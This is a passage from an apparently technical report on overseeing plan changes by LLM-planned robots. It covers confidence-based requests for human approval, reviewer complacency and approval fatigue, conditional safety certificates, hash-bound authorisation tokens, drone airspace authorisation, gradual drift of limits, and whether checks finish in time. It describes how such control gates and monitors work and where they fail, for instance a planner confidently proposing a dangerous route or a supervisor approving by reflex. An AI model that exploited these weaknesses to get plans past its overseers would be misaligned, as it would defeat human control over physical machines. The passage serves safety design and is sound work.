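The calculation uses 401 instead of 400 because the new situation counts as one more case. If it comes from the same mix of situations as the other 400, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands among the first 341 is 341/401, or 85.04%, and if it does, the set includes the right action. Using the 340th score would give 84.79%, just short of the target. An engineer who allows only 5% errors has to use the 381st score, which lowers the confidence threshold, so more actions pass it and the robot asks more often.

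The guarantee is that the right action is in the set at least 85% of the time, averaged over all situations. The robot may be right less often than that when it acts alone. Suppose it acts alone in 60% of situations and every miss falls among them. Then 15 of every 60 unaided actions, or a quarter, could be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover the person's answer. If the robot asks in the other 40% of situations and the supervisor picks the wrong action in a tenth of those, another 4% of situations go wrong. If the engineers collected their cases on quiet night shifts, the guarantee no longer holds on a busy morning.

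If each step of a five-step plan had an independent 85% chance of including the right action, all five would do so only 44% of the time. Engineers can avoid this drop by calibrating on whole plans, using the score of each plan's worst step.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions or make them more useful. *CoFineLLM* (2025) treats a plan as a series of multiple-choice questions, builds the sets in much the same way, and takes conformal prediction into account when fine-tuning the language model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists work by Liang and colleagues (2024) that separates ambiguity from difficulty, and work by Seo and colleagues (2026) that revises plans against explicit assumptions. Separating ambiguity from difficulty matters for approval because a supervisor can easily say which of two crates she meant but may not know which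 grip will hold a wet one.

All these methods ask a person when the planner's confidence is low, but a planner can assign high confidence to a dangerous action. If the calibration cases treated the shortest open route as the right action, the planner might give "cross the loading bay" a confidence of 0.95, and the robot would drive among people without asking. A rule that a person must approve significant changes therefore needs a second trigger based on a change's possible consequences. May Mobility does something similar by having its agents approve choices that may take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

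### What a preview adds

Once the robot has asked for approval, the person has to understand the plan. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface in which a language model turns a written request into a plan for two robot arms. Users can watch the plan in a physics simulation, change it and run it on the real robot when they are satisfied. In a study, 35 people each used three versions of the interface to plan simple kitchen jobs, such as setting a table. One version hid the plan, so users could revise it only by rewording the request. Another listed the main steps. The full version let users play the plan step by step and edit details such as where the gripper should go.

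| Average result | Plan hidden | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | 3.15 | 3.50 |
| Perceived transparency | 4.34 | 4.77 |
| Revisions to the plan | 3.68 | 6.88 |
| Runs in simulation | 4.65 | 7.61 |

People felt more in control with the full version and found the robot easier to understand. The version that only listed the main steps did not significantly change either rating. But users did not complete significantly more of the task with the full version, and they rated its task load higher, at 37.86 compared with 29.92 for the list of steps. The extra load was significant only for the easiest job, clearing a table, where the added detail was probably unnecessary.

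These results provide little evidence about safety. Schroder and colleagues did not measure how often users caught a dangerous plan, and because every version included the simulation, the study cannot show what the simulation contributed. Users felt more in control without a clear gain in success, which should worry anyone who designs an approval screen. A supervisor who feels well informed may approve plans more readily without being better at spotting the bad ones.

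SHRIMP's preview also relies on the same camera as its planner, so if the software puts a cup 10 cm from its real position, the plan will be wrong but the preview will still look correct. The participants sat in front of the robot and could compare the screen with the table. A supervisor in an office would need a live picture of the loading bay beside the preview, much as the rover drivers had ground-level images.

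### The hundredth request

A reviewer who catches a bad plan in a short experiment may miss the same plan after approving good ones all morning. The best-known measurements of this effect come from other kinds of automation, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people would review robot plans.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied how well people catch an automated system's failures in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers carried out several flight tasks in a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task. A supervisor who approves a robot's detours while also running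 a shift is closer to the volunteers with several tasks.

Reviewers are more likely to miss an unsafe plan when unsafe plans are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for target objects in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same rates applied to robot plans and one plan in a hundred was unsafe, a reviewer of 10,000 plans would stop 70 of the 100 unsafe ones and release the other 30. This would be much better than no review, but it would not guarantee safety. In a system with several checks, a better automatic checker makes unsafe plans rarer in the supervisor's queue, so she is more likely to miss each one that remains.

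Repeated requests can have a similar effect. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders that a medical records system showed to clinicians, and found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same patient visit. Tired clinicians dismissed the reminders, but a tired supervisor would tend to approve a robot's plans, because pressing "approve" is usually the quickest way to get rid of a request. An engineer can counter this by keeping the robot stopped, or having it take a safe alternative, until the supervisor has looked at something specific, such as the live picture of the bay.

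The driverless car companies try to limit fatigue in very different ways. According to their letters to Markey, May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora assigns its specialists to 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time, which could conflict when a question deserves a second look. None of the letters includes an error rate for the agents.

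A warehouse could measure how often its supervisor misses a faulty plan. Airport scanners insert pictures of fake weapons among the real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. Each week, an engineer could similarly add to the supervisor's queue a few of the damaged plans used to test a rehearsal, such as a detour with the scan removed. The software would have to keep these plans from reaching any robot, even if the supervisor approved them.

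Such a test would also make it fairer to hold the supervisor responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. An agent who gets a yes-or-no question and a few seconds to answer it risks becoming one. The rover drivers could answer for their decision far better, because they had their own pictures of the ground, the power to redraw the route and a robot that could wait. A company that wants its supervisor to answer for a detour in the same way has to let her refuse it without penalising her for the late crate.

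## Approving the limits of change in advance

Most detours that a supervisor is asked to approve resemble ones she has approved before. She could set limits on acceptable changes once, in advance, instead of judging each detour. For example, robots might be allowed to cross the loading bay at up to 1.5 m/s, carrying up to 50 kg, when no lorry is moving there. A program would approve every plan within these limits, and she would review only the others.

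The main argument for this view is that people make better decisions about limits than about single requests. The supervisor and a safety engineer can spend an afternoon in the bay measuring braking distances and arguing about the blind corner, while the agent who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals had a few seconds. A program also applies the limits the same way to the hundredth request as to the first, and the robot doesn't have to wait for an answer. Warehouses already partly work this way, since the corridors in VDA 5050 let a robot swerve without sending a request to fleet control.

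### Comparing a plan with the approved boundary

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026), a survey and framework, uses the term runtime admission for deciding whether a robot may, under current conditions, do what its planner requests. This requires comparing the request with an approved boundary. According to the framework, the boundary should specify the robot's configuration, tools and payload, the objects it handles, its workspace, how close people may be, the state of communications, the tasks and the supervision. A label such as "indoor operation" is too vague because it leaves out things that directly affect the risk.

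The framework lists six things to verify. For the detour, they might become these questions:

| What the program verifies | Question about the detour |
|---|---|
| Task and capability | Do the limits allow crate transport through the bay? |
| Identity, configuration and health | Is this the tested robot and software, with a working laser scanner? |
| Surroundings and people | Is the floor dry, and who is in the bay? |
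| Permission and supervision | Has fleet control released the route? |
| Monitoring, protection and fallback | Do the motion guard and the emergency stop work? |
| Supporting evidence | Did the tests include a 40 kg crate on this floor? |

The last question is easy to forget. A healthy robot on a released route should still fail admission if every test used 20 kg crates and the plan calls for a load those tests don't cover.

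The program then has four possible answers. It can allow the detour as planned or restrict it, for instance to a lower speed because somebody is nearby. It can deny the detour, as it should if the laser scanner has failed. Or it can escalate the decision to a person if the limits don't settle the case, such as when the route crosses a newly painted line on the floor. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for drones. Every planned action has to stay within a safety envelope. If a choice is uncertain or costly, the drone delays it and sends the operator images, its plan with the reasons, and an estimate of the cost.

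Designers have to be careful with escalation. If the program escalates whenever a reading is slightly unusual, the supervisor gets her old queue back.

Admission also has to continue after the robot sets off, because the floor can get wet on the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving each monitored condition a threshold, a response and a deadline for that response. This is a proposal based on existing research, not the result of tests on working robots.

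### A certificate with conditions

The robot's manufacturer can test the laser scanner but has probably never seen the doors and cameras of this bay. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are meant for safety claims that depend on other people's equipment. In *WAP*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) write that safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies issue these certificates in advance, after checking the safety argument by hand. A computer then evaluates the conditions during operation.

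Each ConSert contains one or more guarantees that a component can offer. A guarantee may depend on demands, which are safety properties that another system must guarantee, and on runtime evidence, which is any true-or-false test that a program can run during operation. A Boolean function (a formula of "and" and "or") links the guarantee to its demands and evidence.

Schneider and colleagues use a tractor pulling a baler that controls the tractor's speed and steering. The danger is that the tractor might accelerate by itself from a standstill. The function that prevents this must meet a stricter integrity level near houses, where bystanders are more likely, than in a remote field. The certificate therefore has three levels of guarantee. The highest permits full automation, the middle one permits it only in certain areas, and the lowest is always available but excludes automated steering and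 starting from a standstill.

A small ConSert for the warehouse robot could use one demand and three pieces of runtime evidence:

- *D*: the dock system guarantees that no lorry will move
- *S*: the laser scanner has passed its self-test
- *L*: the load is no more than 50 kg
- *F*: the floor is dry

The engineer then writes a function for each guarantee, starting with the most useful:

*g*₁ (cross at up to 1.5 m/s) = *D* and *S* and *L* and *F*

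*g*₂ (cross at up to 0.5 m/s) = *D* and *S* and *L*

*g*₃ (do not enter the bay) = true

| Time | *D* | *S* | *L* | *F* | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, bay locked and dry | true | true | true | true | *g*₁, up to 1.5 m/s |
| 10:01, a pallet leaks | true | true | true | false | *g*₂, up to 0.5 m/s |
| 10:04, a lorry is cleared to leave | false | true | true | false | *g*₃, stay out |

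Nobody has to approve the change at 10:01, because the people who issued the certificate already decided how the robot should respond to a wet floor. But the last row shows a mistake in the certificate: if the robot is halfway across the bay at 10:04, it can no longer stay out of it. The engineer needs another guarantee that the robot can leave the bay safely, and the dock system would have to keep the lorry locked until the robot has left.

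The robot and the dock also have to agree on what *D* means. *Overture*, a handbook from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that develops ConSerts, describes a program that first checks whether the certificates are compatible. A guarantee can meet a demand only if both concern the same type of service and their values fit. For instance, if the robot needs to know within 0.5 seconds that a lorry has been cleared, a dock that guarantees a warning within 0.2 seconds meets the demand. During operation, a monitor keeps evaluating the functions. To filter out noise, it goes by the majority of recent readings, so with three readings, even a real leak has to show up in two of them before *F* becomes false.

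Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos developed a tool that generates code for such monitors and demonstrated it on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. In a project with Hitachi, Fraunhofer IESE combined ConSerts with dynamic risk assessment for mobile robots in logistics and found that the robots could drive faster on average than under fixed worst-case limits. A warehouse would want that speed gain, but the evaluation took place in simulation.

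### A token for one exact plan

Once the program has admitted a plan, an authorisation token ensures that the robot runs that plan and not a later version of it. The token ties the permission to the plan's exact content.

The first step is to write the plan in a fixed format, with a set order, units and number of decimal places, so that the same plan always produces the same text. A program then computes a hash, a short number derived from the whole text. The following toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the detour has four waypoints, in metres on the warehouse map:

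(12, 4), (18, 4), (18, 9), (25, 9)

The hash starts at zero. For each coordinate in turn, the calculation multiplies the current value by 31, adds the coordinate, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The first coordinate gives 12 and the second gives 12 × 31 + 4 = 376. The third gives 11,674, which leaves a remainder of 1,701. After all eight coordinates, the hash is 8,135.

The issuer, which here is the admission program, puts this number in a token with the other information that the executor will need:

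| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan hash | 8135 |
| Issuer | Admission program for the loading bay |
| State it was checked against | Map 212, limits version 7, load 40 kg, dock locked |
| Expiry | 10:02:00 |

It then signs the token with a secret key. Anyone can compute a hash, so without a signature a faulty planner could produce a token for its own plan.

Before the robot drives off, the executor checks the token's signature and expiry time and compares the recorded state with the current one. It also recomputes the hash from the plan it is about to run. If every check passes, it marks the token as used and starts the plan.

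Suppose the planner moves the third waypoint by one metre, from (18, 9) to (18, 10), after approval. The executor then calculates 9,096 instead of 8,135, so it does not run the plan. The planner has to submit the new route for admission, even if the change is harmless.

The toy hash has only 9,973 possible values, so anyone could easily construct another plan with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has found a practical way to produce two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

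The designer still has to decide what counts as the plan's content. The toy hash covers only the waypoints, so doubling the speed would leave it unchanged. A hash of the exact trajectory would change with every swerve, and a robot that recomputes its route once a second would need a new token each time. A reasonable compromise is to hash the route, the width of the corridor around it, the top speed and the maximum load, and to leave small movements inside the corridor to the motion guard. The designer also has to decide what happens when a token expires. The executor could require a valid token before each stretch of the route, but a token that expires partway through a stretch should not make the robot stop in the lorry lane.

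### Two systems that separate proposing from releasing

Two systems published in 2026 show how parts of this design work in practice. One controls stationary equipment in a physics laboratory and the other only processes text, so neither is a mobile robot.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory system. At Duke University, an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs control code for an experiment that traps single charged atoms and molecules with electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. Each of the agent's commands needs a token tied to the command's exact contents before it can reach the equipment, and each automatically issued token works only once.

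To issue a token automatically, a program screens the agent's code for forbidden constructs and runs it in a simulation. The simulation lists every operation the code would perform, and the program compares each one with the limits the operator has set for that device. The program blocks the code if any operation falls outside those limits. If the code uses a device for which the operator has set no limits, the program also blocks it and refers the decision to a person. A person must also approve any action that could cause irreversible damage. This process resembles runtime admission but lacks "restrict", one of the four outcomes.

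In the researchers' own tests, the system blocked commands that exceeded its configured limits and did not wrongly reject any of 631 ordinary calibration scripts. However, its code screening and simulation still have gaps.

The program also stores the hash of each script that passes, so that an identical script can get a new token without another simulation. A modified script has to start again. Stored approvals don't expire, even when the operator tightens a limit, so a script approved under the old limit can still run until the operator cancels its approval by hand. Wang and colleagues chose this design because repeating every simulation after every adjustment would take too long. The "limits version 7" entry in the warehouse token offers a partial solution, because when version 8 comes into force, the executor can reject all the older tokens without anybody having to find them.

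A more important restriction for robots is that the simulation assumes one fixed result for each measurement, so it can verify only code whose operations don't depend on those results. Calibration scripts can often meet this condition, but warehouse plans rarely can, because a robot must at least stop when somebody steps in front of it. A token for such a plan would have to cover all its branches or leave those reactions to a separate guard.

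İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, tested a gate on the narrower task of working out from a written requirement which measurement a sensor channel carries and whether its sign is positive or negative. A wrong sign can make a controller increase an error instead of correcting it. When a conventional text parser can't read the requirement, a small language model proposes an answer. A separate program releases that answer only if it can derive both the measurement and the sign from the text under fixed rules, regardless of the model's confidence.

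Of the 144 test tasks, 48 had no correct answer because the text was incomplete or contradictory. The model received 22 of these and produced a finished plan for 21, all of which the gate rejected. Across the whole test, the gate released 83 plans, none of them wrong, which puts the error rate below about 3.5% at 95% confidence if the tasks are independent. İşcan cautions that they are not fully independent. In a later run on new tasks, one of 146 released plans was wrong.

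These results reflect the gate more than the model. When İşcan replaced the model's output with blank plans, the gate released the same 83 answers, using the text and the replies of a simulated user who was always right. Real users make mistakes, and in a separate test with wrong replies, the gate released a wrong answer in 169 of 431 cases (39%). It could reject a wrong reply only if the text contradicted it, and the program had often asked because the text did not answer the question.

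An admission program has the same weakness. It can reject a planner's invented claim that the dock is locked if it gets the dock's status from a source other than the planner. But if that status comes from a supervisor who ticked the wrong box, the program will admit the detour and issue a valid token.

### Drone flights in U-space

European drone rules use advance approval for machines that move among other traffic. EU Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, covers U-space, the airspace that a member state designates for drone flights supported by digital services. The state assesses the risks and sets the conditions for each area. A certified company, called a U-space service provider, authorises each flight there.

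Before each flight, the drone's operator sends the provider a request with details including the planned path in space and time, the aircraft's serial number and endurance, and the procedure for a lost radio link. The provider checks the path against airspace restrictions and other authorised flights. If it conflicts with neither, the provider accepts the request and gives the operator deviation thresholds, which set how far the drone may stray from the path. Once the request is accepted, the operator must activate the authorisation when the drone is ready to take off. If a gust pushes the drone sideways during the flight, that doesn't count as a deviation as long as the drone stays within the thresholds.

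An operator who can no longer keep within the thresholds has to request a new authorisation rather than edit the old one. The new path has to fit around flights that the provider has already accepted, unless the operator's own flight has priority, as certain emergency and police flights do. The provider can also change or withdraw an authorisation during the flight, for example when a crewed aircraft in distress needs the airspace.

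For the warehouse, the equivalent would be a corridor with a stated width and a time slot. If the robot can't stay within them, it must request a new authorisation, and fleet control can close the corridor at any time. Unlike the token design, the U-space regulation doesn't require the drone's autopilot to compare its route with the approved one and prevent the flight if they differ. It makes the operator responsible for complying with the authorisation. U-space authorisation mainly keeps flights apart and does not establish that a particular drone is airworthy.

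### Who may widen the limits

One objection to advance approval is that people can weaken the check by changing the limits. If the program rejects a 55 kg crate, somebody in a hurry may find it easier to raise the limit to 60 kg than to unpack the crate. The program would then check every later plan correctly, but against the higher limit.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving each model, user, service and robot only the permissions that its role requires. The planner should therefore be unable to edit the limits, for the same reason that RoboSAPIENS rules out rewriting the Legitimate step. A shift supervisor may need permission to close the bay but not to raise its speed limit. Whoever is responsible for the safety assessment should decide whether to raise it. U-space already divides authority this way, since a provider authorises flights but cannot relax the conditions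 that the state has set. ConSerts also have a technical safeguard, because engineers using Fraunhofer IESE's tools compile the functions into the monitor. New sensor readings can then change which guarantee applies but cannot add one.

It makes sense to let more people tighten the limits than widen them, since a mistaken restriction usually causes only delays. But closing a bay, for example, could send every robot past a fire exit, so the program should check the effects of tighter limits too.

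Widening a limit also requires new evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires an impact analysis for changes such as new authority policies and expanded operating areas. EU law also treats some changes determined in advance differently from unplanned ones. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes assessing each use together with its context, and repeating the assessment as the system enters new contexts. The warehouse might first approve "crate transport, empty bay" and later consider "crate transport, bay with trained staff". A year without accidents in the empty bay would be good evidence for the first pair but little evidence for the second, because the robot never had to avoid anybody.

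An urgent exception doesn't have to change the limits. If the 55 kg crate contains medicine, a person with the right authority can issue a token for that one plan, with a low speed and an early expiry time. The laboratory at Duke also lets people issue tokens, but those tokens can allow repeated use and remain valid across sessions until somebody revokes them. If a warehouse copied this, an exception meant for one plan could still be in force months later.

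### When small changes add up

Even if the limits stay the same, a series of permitted changes can produce a plan that nobody would have approved. Suppose the program allows any new plan that is at most 10% faster than the last one. Starting from 1 m/s, five 10% increases give 1.1⁵ = 1.61 m/s and eight give 2.14 m/s. The engineer can prevent this drift by measuring every change from the plan that people originally approved, so that the program rejects anything above 1.1 m/s.

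Changes to different quantities are harder to control because each can stay within its own limit. A robot's stopping distance is roughly

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking rate. Suppose the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the robot is using its backup camera, which sees reliably for 1.6 m. One permitted change raises the speed, and another adds a heavier crate, which weakens the braking.

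| Plan | Speed | Braking rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally approved | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.83 m |
| Faster | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.50 m |
| Heavier crate | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.00 m |
| Faster with heavier crate | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.88 m |

Either change alone is safe, but together they leave the robot unable to stop within the distance it can see. The solution is to limit the stopping distance as well as the speed and the load. The trapped-ion laboratory has a similar problem when several channels feed one laser beam, because their combined power can be too high even if each is within its limit. Wang and colleagues leave the operator to set a limit on the total. Their program also checks only the operations in each script, on the grounds that an earlier review has already covered any setting left over from a previous run. That reasoning is sound only if settings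 that are safe separately are also safe together.

Totals can also build up across a fleet. If each of 30 robots may cross the bay once an hour, there could be a crossing every two minutes, even though the people who set the limit expected only occasional detours. U-space addresses one form of this problem by comparing each new flight with all the flights already authorised. An admission program could do the same for routes through the bay and cap the total number of crossings. The program would need a reliable running count, which is one practical reason to store approvals.

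*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats frequent replanning and frequent interventions by a safety filter as possible signs that the safety margin is shrinking, and recommends a cap on automatic recovery attempts. For example, with a cap of four detours an hour, the program could escalate the fifth even if it meets every other limit.

Engineers can set totals only for the combinations they think of. Somebody therefore has to compare how the robots work now with what was originally approved, perhaps once a month, and look at the whole difference instead of the latest step. If that person accepts the current operation as the new starting point each time, the drift will continue with their approval.

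## Whether a check can finish before the robot must act

A check of a changed plan may have to finish while the robot is moving. Engineers who check whole plans accept that this takes time, and argue that the robot can slow down or stop until the check is finished. Those who safeguard the robot's motion reply that there is often too little time, because the robot may reach a hazard before the new plan has been checked.

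Suppose a robot drives at 1.2 m/s, brakes at 0.8 m/s² and keeps its speed while it waits 2 s for a verdict. It covers 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 m during the wait. If the answer is no, it needs another *v*²/(2*a*) = 1.44/1.6 = 0.9 m to brake, so it must have 3.3 m of clear floor ahead when the check begins. With a clear distance *d*, the longest wait it can afford is

*T* = (*d* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v*

| Speed | 2 m clear | 3.3 m clear | 5 m clear |
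|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 3.0 s | 5.1 s | 8.0 s |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.9 s | 2.0 s | 3.4 s |
| 2.0 m/s | cannot stop | 0.4 s | 1.3 s |

Halving the speed from 1.2 to 0.6 m/s more than doubles the available time, which supports the engineers who would slow the robot down. If a fallen pallet has already stopped the robot, a 15-second check adds only 15 seconds of delay. The opposing argument is strongest for a fast robot that can see only a short distance ahead.

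### Why checking time grows

An exhaustive checker must account for every state the model can reach, and each new yes-or-no fact, such as whether the bay door is open, can double the number of states. Ten facts give up to 1,024 states, 20 give up to about a million and 30 up to about a billion. Tracking positions adds even more. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a robot has 10,000 possible positions. The robot and one person have 100 million combinations, and a second person raises that to a trillion. A program that examined a million states a second would need 100 seconds for one person and more than 11 days for two. Good tools handle many states as a group, but this often only delays the problem until the model gets larger.

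A fixed list of actions whose outcomes are certain is much faster to check, because the checker visits only the states along the plan. *GARV* (2026) timed RoboGuard's check on 28 short plans. It took 0.54 ms on average, and 0.69 ms after the system added further events to the plans. These times exclude running the language model and building the checker, so a complete verdict takes longer. The number of states grows very rapidly when the checker must also allow for moving people and slipping wheels.

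### Cheaper checks and what they give up

One way to save time is to look only a few moves ahead. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, built a small model checker into a robot that runs on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle, the program builds a temporary model of the surroundings with only 15 states, enough for sequences of up to four moves. It then tests the claim that no safe sequence leads to open floor:

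¬(*safe* U (*safe* and *horizon*))

Here *horizon* means that the robot sees no obstacle ahead. If the claim is false, the checker returns a safe sequence as a counterexample, and the robot uses that sequence as its plan.

This took at most 21.62 ms, well within the researchers' deadline of 100 ms. In 45 runs that involved leaving a dead end, the robot had no collisions, whereas a controller that looked one move ahead had three. The scanner was slower than the checker, completing only about five scans a second. But the method assumes that nothing else moves, and it doesn't steer towards a destination. The robot once needed three plans in a row to leave a dead end. The method also writes its own plans, so its speed doesn't show how long it would take to check a detour from another planner.

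Chandler and colleagues built their own checker because of an earlier experiment that used the model checker SPIN with a simulated car that had to overtake. Verification took around 20 ms, but compiling the model and exchanging messages with the simulator brought the total delay to about 3 s.

Another way to save time is to use a coarser model. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight quadrotors outdoors, each with a Raspberry Pi 4. Every half second, each drone calculates a box that contains everywhere it could be during the next 4 s, broadcasts it and compares it with the boxes it receives. The first pass treats the 4 s as a single step, which produces a large box quickly. The program then keeps halving the step and recalculating to get a smaller box until time runs out.

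A box that overestimates where a drone could be can't make the check miss a collision, but it can make the drone brake for one that would never happen. In one comparison, the boxes of two drones overlapped after 1 ms of calculation, while 50 ms of calculation showed that the drones would stay apart. A coarse model is therefore safe when it overestimates where things could be, but it weakens the guarantee when it leaves something out, for example by giving a loaded robot the braking distance of an empty one.

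Sampling avoids the need to explore every state. Henkel and colleagues compared AS2FM, the statistical tool that found the fault in the assembly robot's recovery routine, with BehaVerify, which checks behaviour trees exhaustively. They used both tools to check a robot that visits random goals on a square grid, running them on a computer with an Intel i7-11850H processor and 32 GB of memory. As the sides of the grid got longer, AS2FM's running time grew linearly and BehaVerify's grew exponentially. BehaVerify was still faster up to a grid size of 110, because AS2FM also models the messages between a robot's programs.

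That is good evidence that sampling handles large models better, although it comes from one example that AS2FM's developers chose. AS2FM's result is also weaker, because sampling can miss a rare fault in the model that an exhaustive check would find.

### When a late answer counts as a failure

Some ways to save time don't weaken the guarantee. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes GeoDiff, a planner that must produce a route and a certificate that the robot will clear every obstacle and stop inside its goal. The planner stores geometric calculations that many candidate routes share, and when a route narrowly misses the goal, it tries shifting the final stretch. The checker still tests every repaired route in full. In 139 simulated tasks, a robot measuring 0.90 by 0.62 m had to go through a door, turn and stop within 5 cm of a target. The two techniques raised the number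 of certified tasks from 44 to 61 under the same 15 s limit.

A certificate that arrived after the time limit counted as a failure, even if it later proved correct. With a limit of 5 s instead of 15 s, GeoDiff certified only 20 of the 139 tasks. Some tasks may have had no certifiable solution. The software also ran in Python, so a faster version might do better. Still, finding a route was easier than certifying one. One established planner found routes for 119 tasks, but after conversion to the format the checker accepts, only 13 of those routes led to a certificate in time.

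The last column below shows how far the warehouse robot would drive at 1.2 m/s during each check, before it began to brake.

| What took the time | Where it ran | Time | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler and colleagues: plan of up to four moves | Raspberry Pi 3B | at most 21.62 ms | 2.6 cm |
| Phillips and colleagues: box for 4 s of flight | Raspberry Pi 4 | at most 5.3 ms | 0.6 cm |
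| The same, with the radio broadcast | Raspberry Pi 4 and mesh radio | at most 2.8 s | 3.3 m |
| Henkel and colleagues: model of the assembly robot | Intel i7-11850H | under 1 s | under 1.2 m |
| Zheng and colleagues: route and certificate | Linux computer | 15 s limit, 61 of 139 in time | 18 m |

The short times come from checks that cover only the next few moves or seconds, as engineers who favour motion guards would expect. But the drone results also show that a faster algorithm may not help. Phillips and colleagues estimate that each drone's processor could handle messages from nearly 4,000 others, and that the radio would fail with far fewer.

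The radio also lost about 40% of the messages. If losses are independent, at least one of five messages arrives with a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, so Phillips and colleagues want five messages to fit into the 4 s that each box covers. With an average broadcast time of about 0.5 s, the interval between messages can be at most (4 − 0.5)/4 = 0.875 s. Their printed formula adds the broadcast time instead of subtracting it, which would wrongly allow a slower radio a longer interval. The drones' interval of 0.5 s meets the 0.875 s limit, but at the longest measured broadcast time the limit falls to 0.31 s. An interval exactly at the limit also leaves no time to brake after the fifth message. In the tests, the drones detected all 140 collisions that the researchers tried to force, on average 3.2 s ahead.

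### When the bay changes during the check

A verdict can arrive in time and still be out of date, because something may happen while the checker is working. Baxter and colleagues offer two versions of the MAPLE-K loop, which handle this differently. Suppose planning takes 0.5 s, checking takes 2 s and the other steps take no time. The robot finds the pallet at 0 s, and a lorry backs into the bay at 1 s. The checker uses the state of the bay when the check began.

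| Time | Parallel version | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Plan submits the detour | Plan submits the detour |
| 1.0 s | Plan starts on a new route | The lorry has to wait its turn |
| 1.5 s | The new route is ready | The first check continues |
| 2.5 s | Legitimate accepts the old detour and starts on the new route | Legitimate accepts the old detour, and planning can start again |
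| 4.5 s | Verdict on the new route | The second check continues |
| 5.0 s | | Verdict on the new route |

The parallel version saves only half a second, because Legitimate takes a new request only after finishing the last one. In both versions, Legitimate approves the detour 1.5 s after the lorry arrives. The sequential version keeps a single plan in the loop, so Execute can't receive approval for a plan that Plan has already replaced. But if the loop also has to finish executing the detour before it analyses the lorry, the delay could be much longer than the table shows.

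The expiry time in an authorisation token limits how old an approval can get. The drones likewise discard a box after its 4 s, and Zheng and colleagues tie each certificate to a set of observations and a period of validity. But a lorry can arrive well before the approval expires, so the token's record of the state matters as much as its expiry time.

The loop could instead cancel a check whenever something changes, but in a busy bay it might then never finish one. Suppose changes arrive at random, once every 2 s on average, and each one restarts the check. A 2-second check has a 37% chance of finishing before the next change, and the robot waits 3.4 s on average for a result. For a 10-second check, the chance is below 1% and the average wait is almost five minutes. The loop should therefore restart a check only when a fact that the plan relies on changes. New routes can cause the same problem.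 If Nav2 proposes a route every second and each one cancels the check of the last, a checker that needs 2 seconds will never approve any of them.

### What the robot does while it waits

The simplest approach is to withhold the new plan until the check is complete. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is safe only if the robot can still make a valid stop from its current state. Fail-safe planning meets this condition by keeping a verified stop ready at the end of every stretch of motion.

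Chandler and colleagues' robot keeps driving while it plans. An obstacle in an outer zone triggers the planning, but the robot starts the new plan only when the obstacle reaches an inner zone. At 1.2 m/s, a gap of 36 cm between the zones would leave enough time for one laser scan and the full 100 ms deadline. The drones instead brake as soon as they detect a possible collision and hover until the ground station gives the all-clear.

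Waiting can also cause harm. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars treated the junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked a person for confirmation. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with failed lights that day, but that a spike in requests delayed the replies and added to the congestion. An automatic checker could create a similar queue. If 30 warehouse robots share a checker that takes 2 s per plan, and a jammed door makes them all replan at once, the last robot waits a minute for its result, a delay that a test with one robot would not reveal.

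Some robots can't stop at all. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, so the closest it can come to waiting is to fly in a circle. At a speed *v* and a bank angle φ, the radius of the circle is

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan φ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 m/s and 30 degrees, that is 71 m. The drone therefore needs a clear space more than 140 m wide, as well as enough battery for the wait and the rest of the flight. A large ship may need kilometres to stop, and wind and current keep moving it afterwards. If it drifts at 0.5 m/s, a ten-minute check moves it 300 m, possibly towards rocks. For these machines, the engineer has to replace the braking distance with the time and space needed to reach a holding pattern, and verify that pattern before the robot needs it. If there is no room for one, the robot needs a plan that somebody has already checked, such as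 a diversion prepared before departure.

### Worst-case checking time against available time

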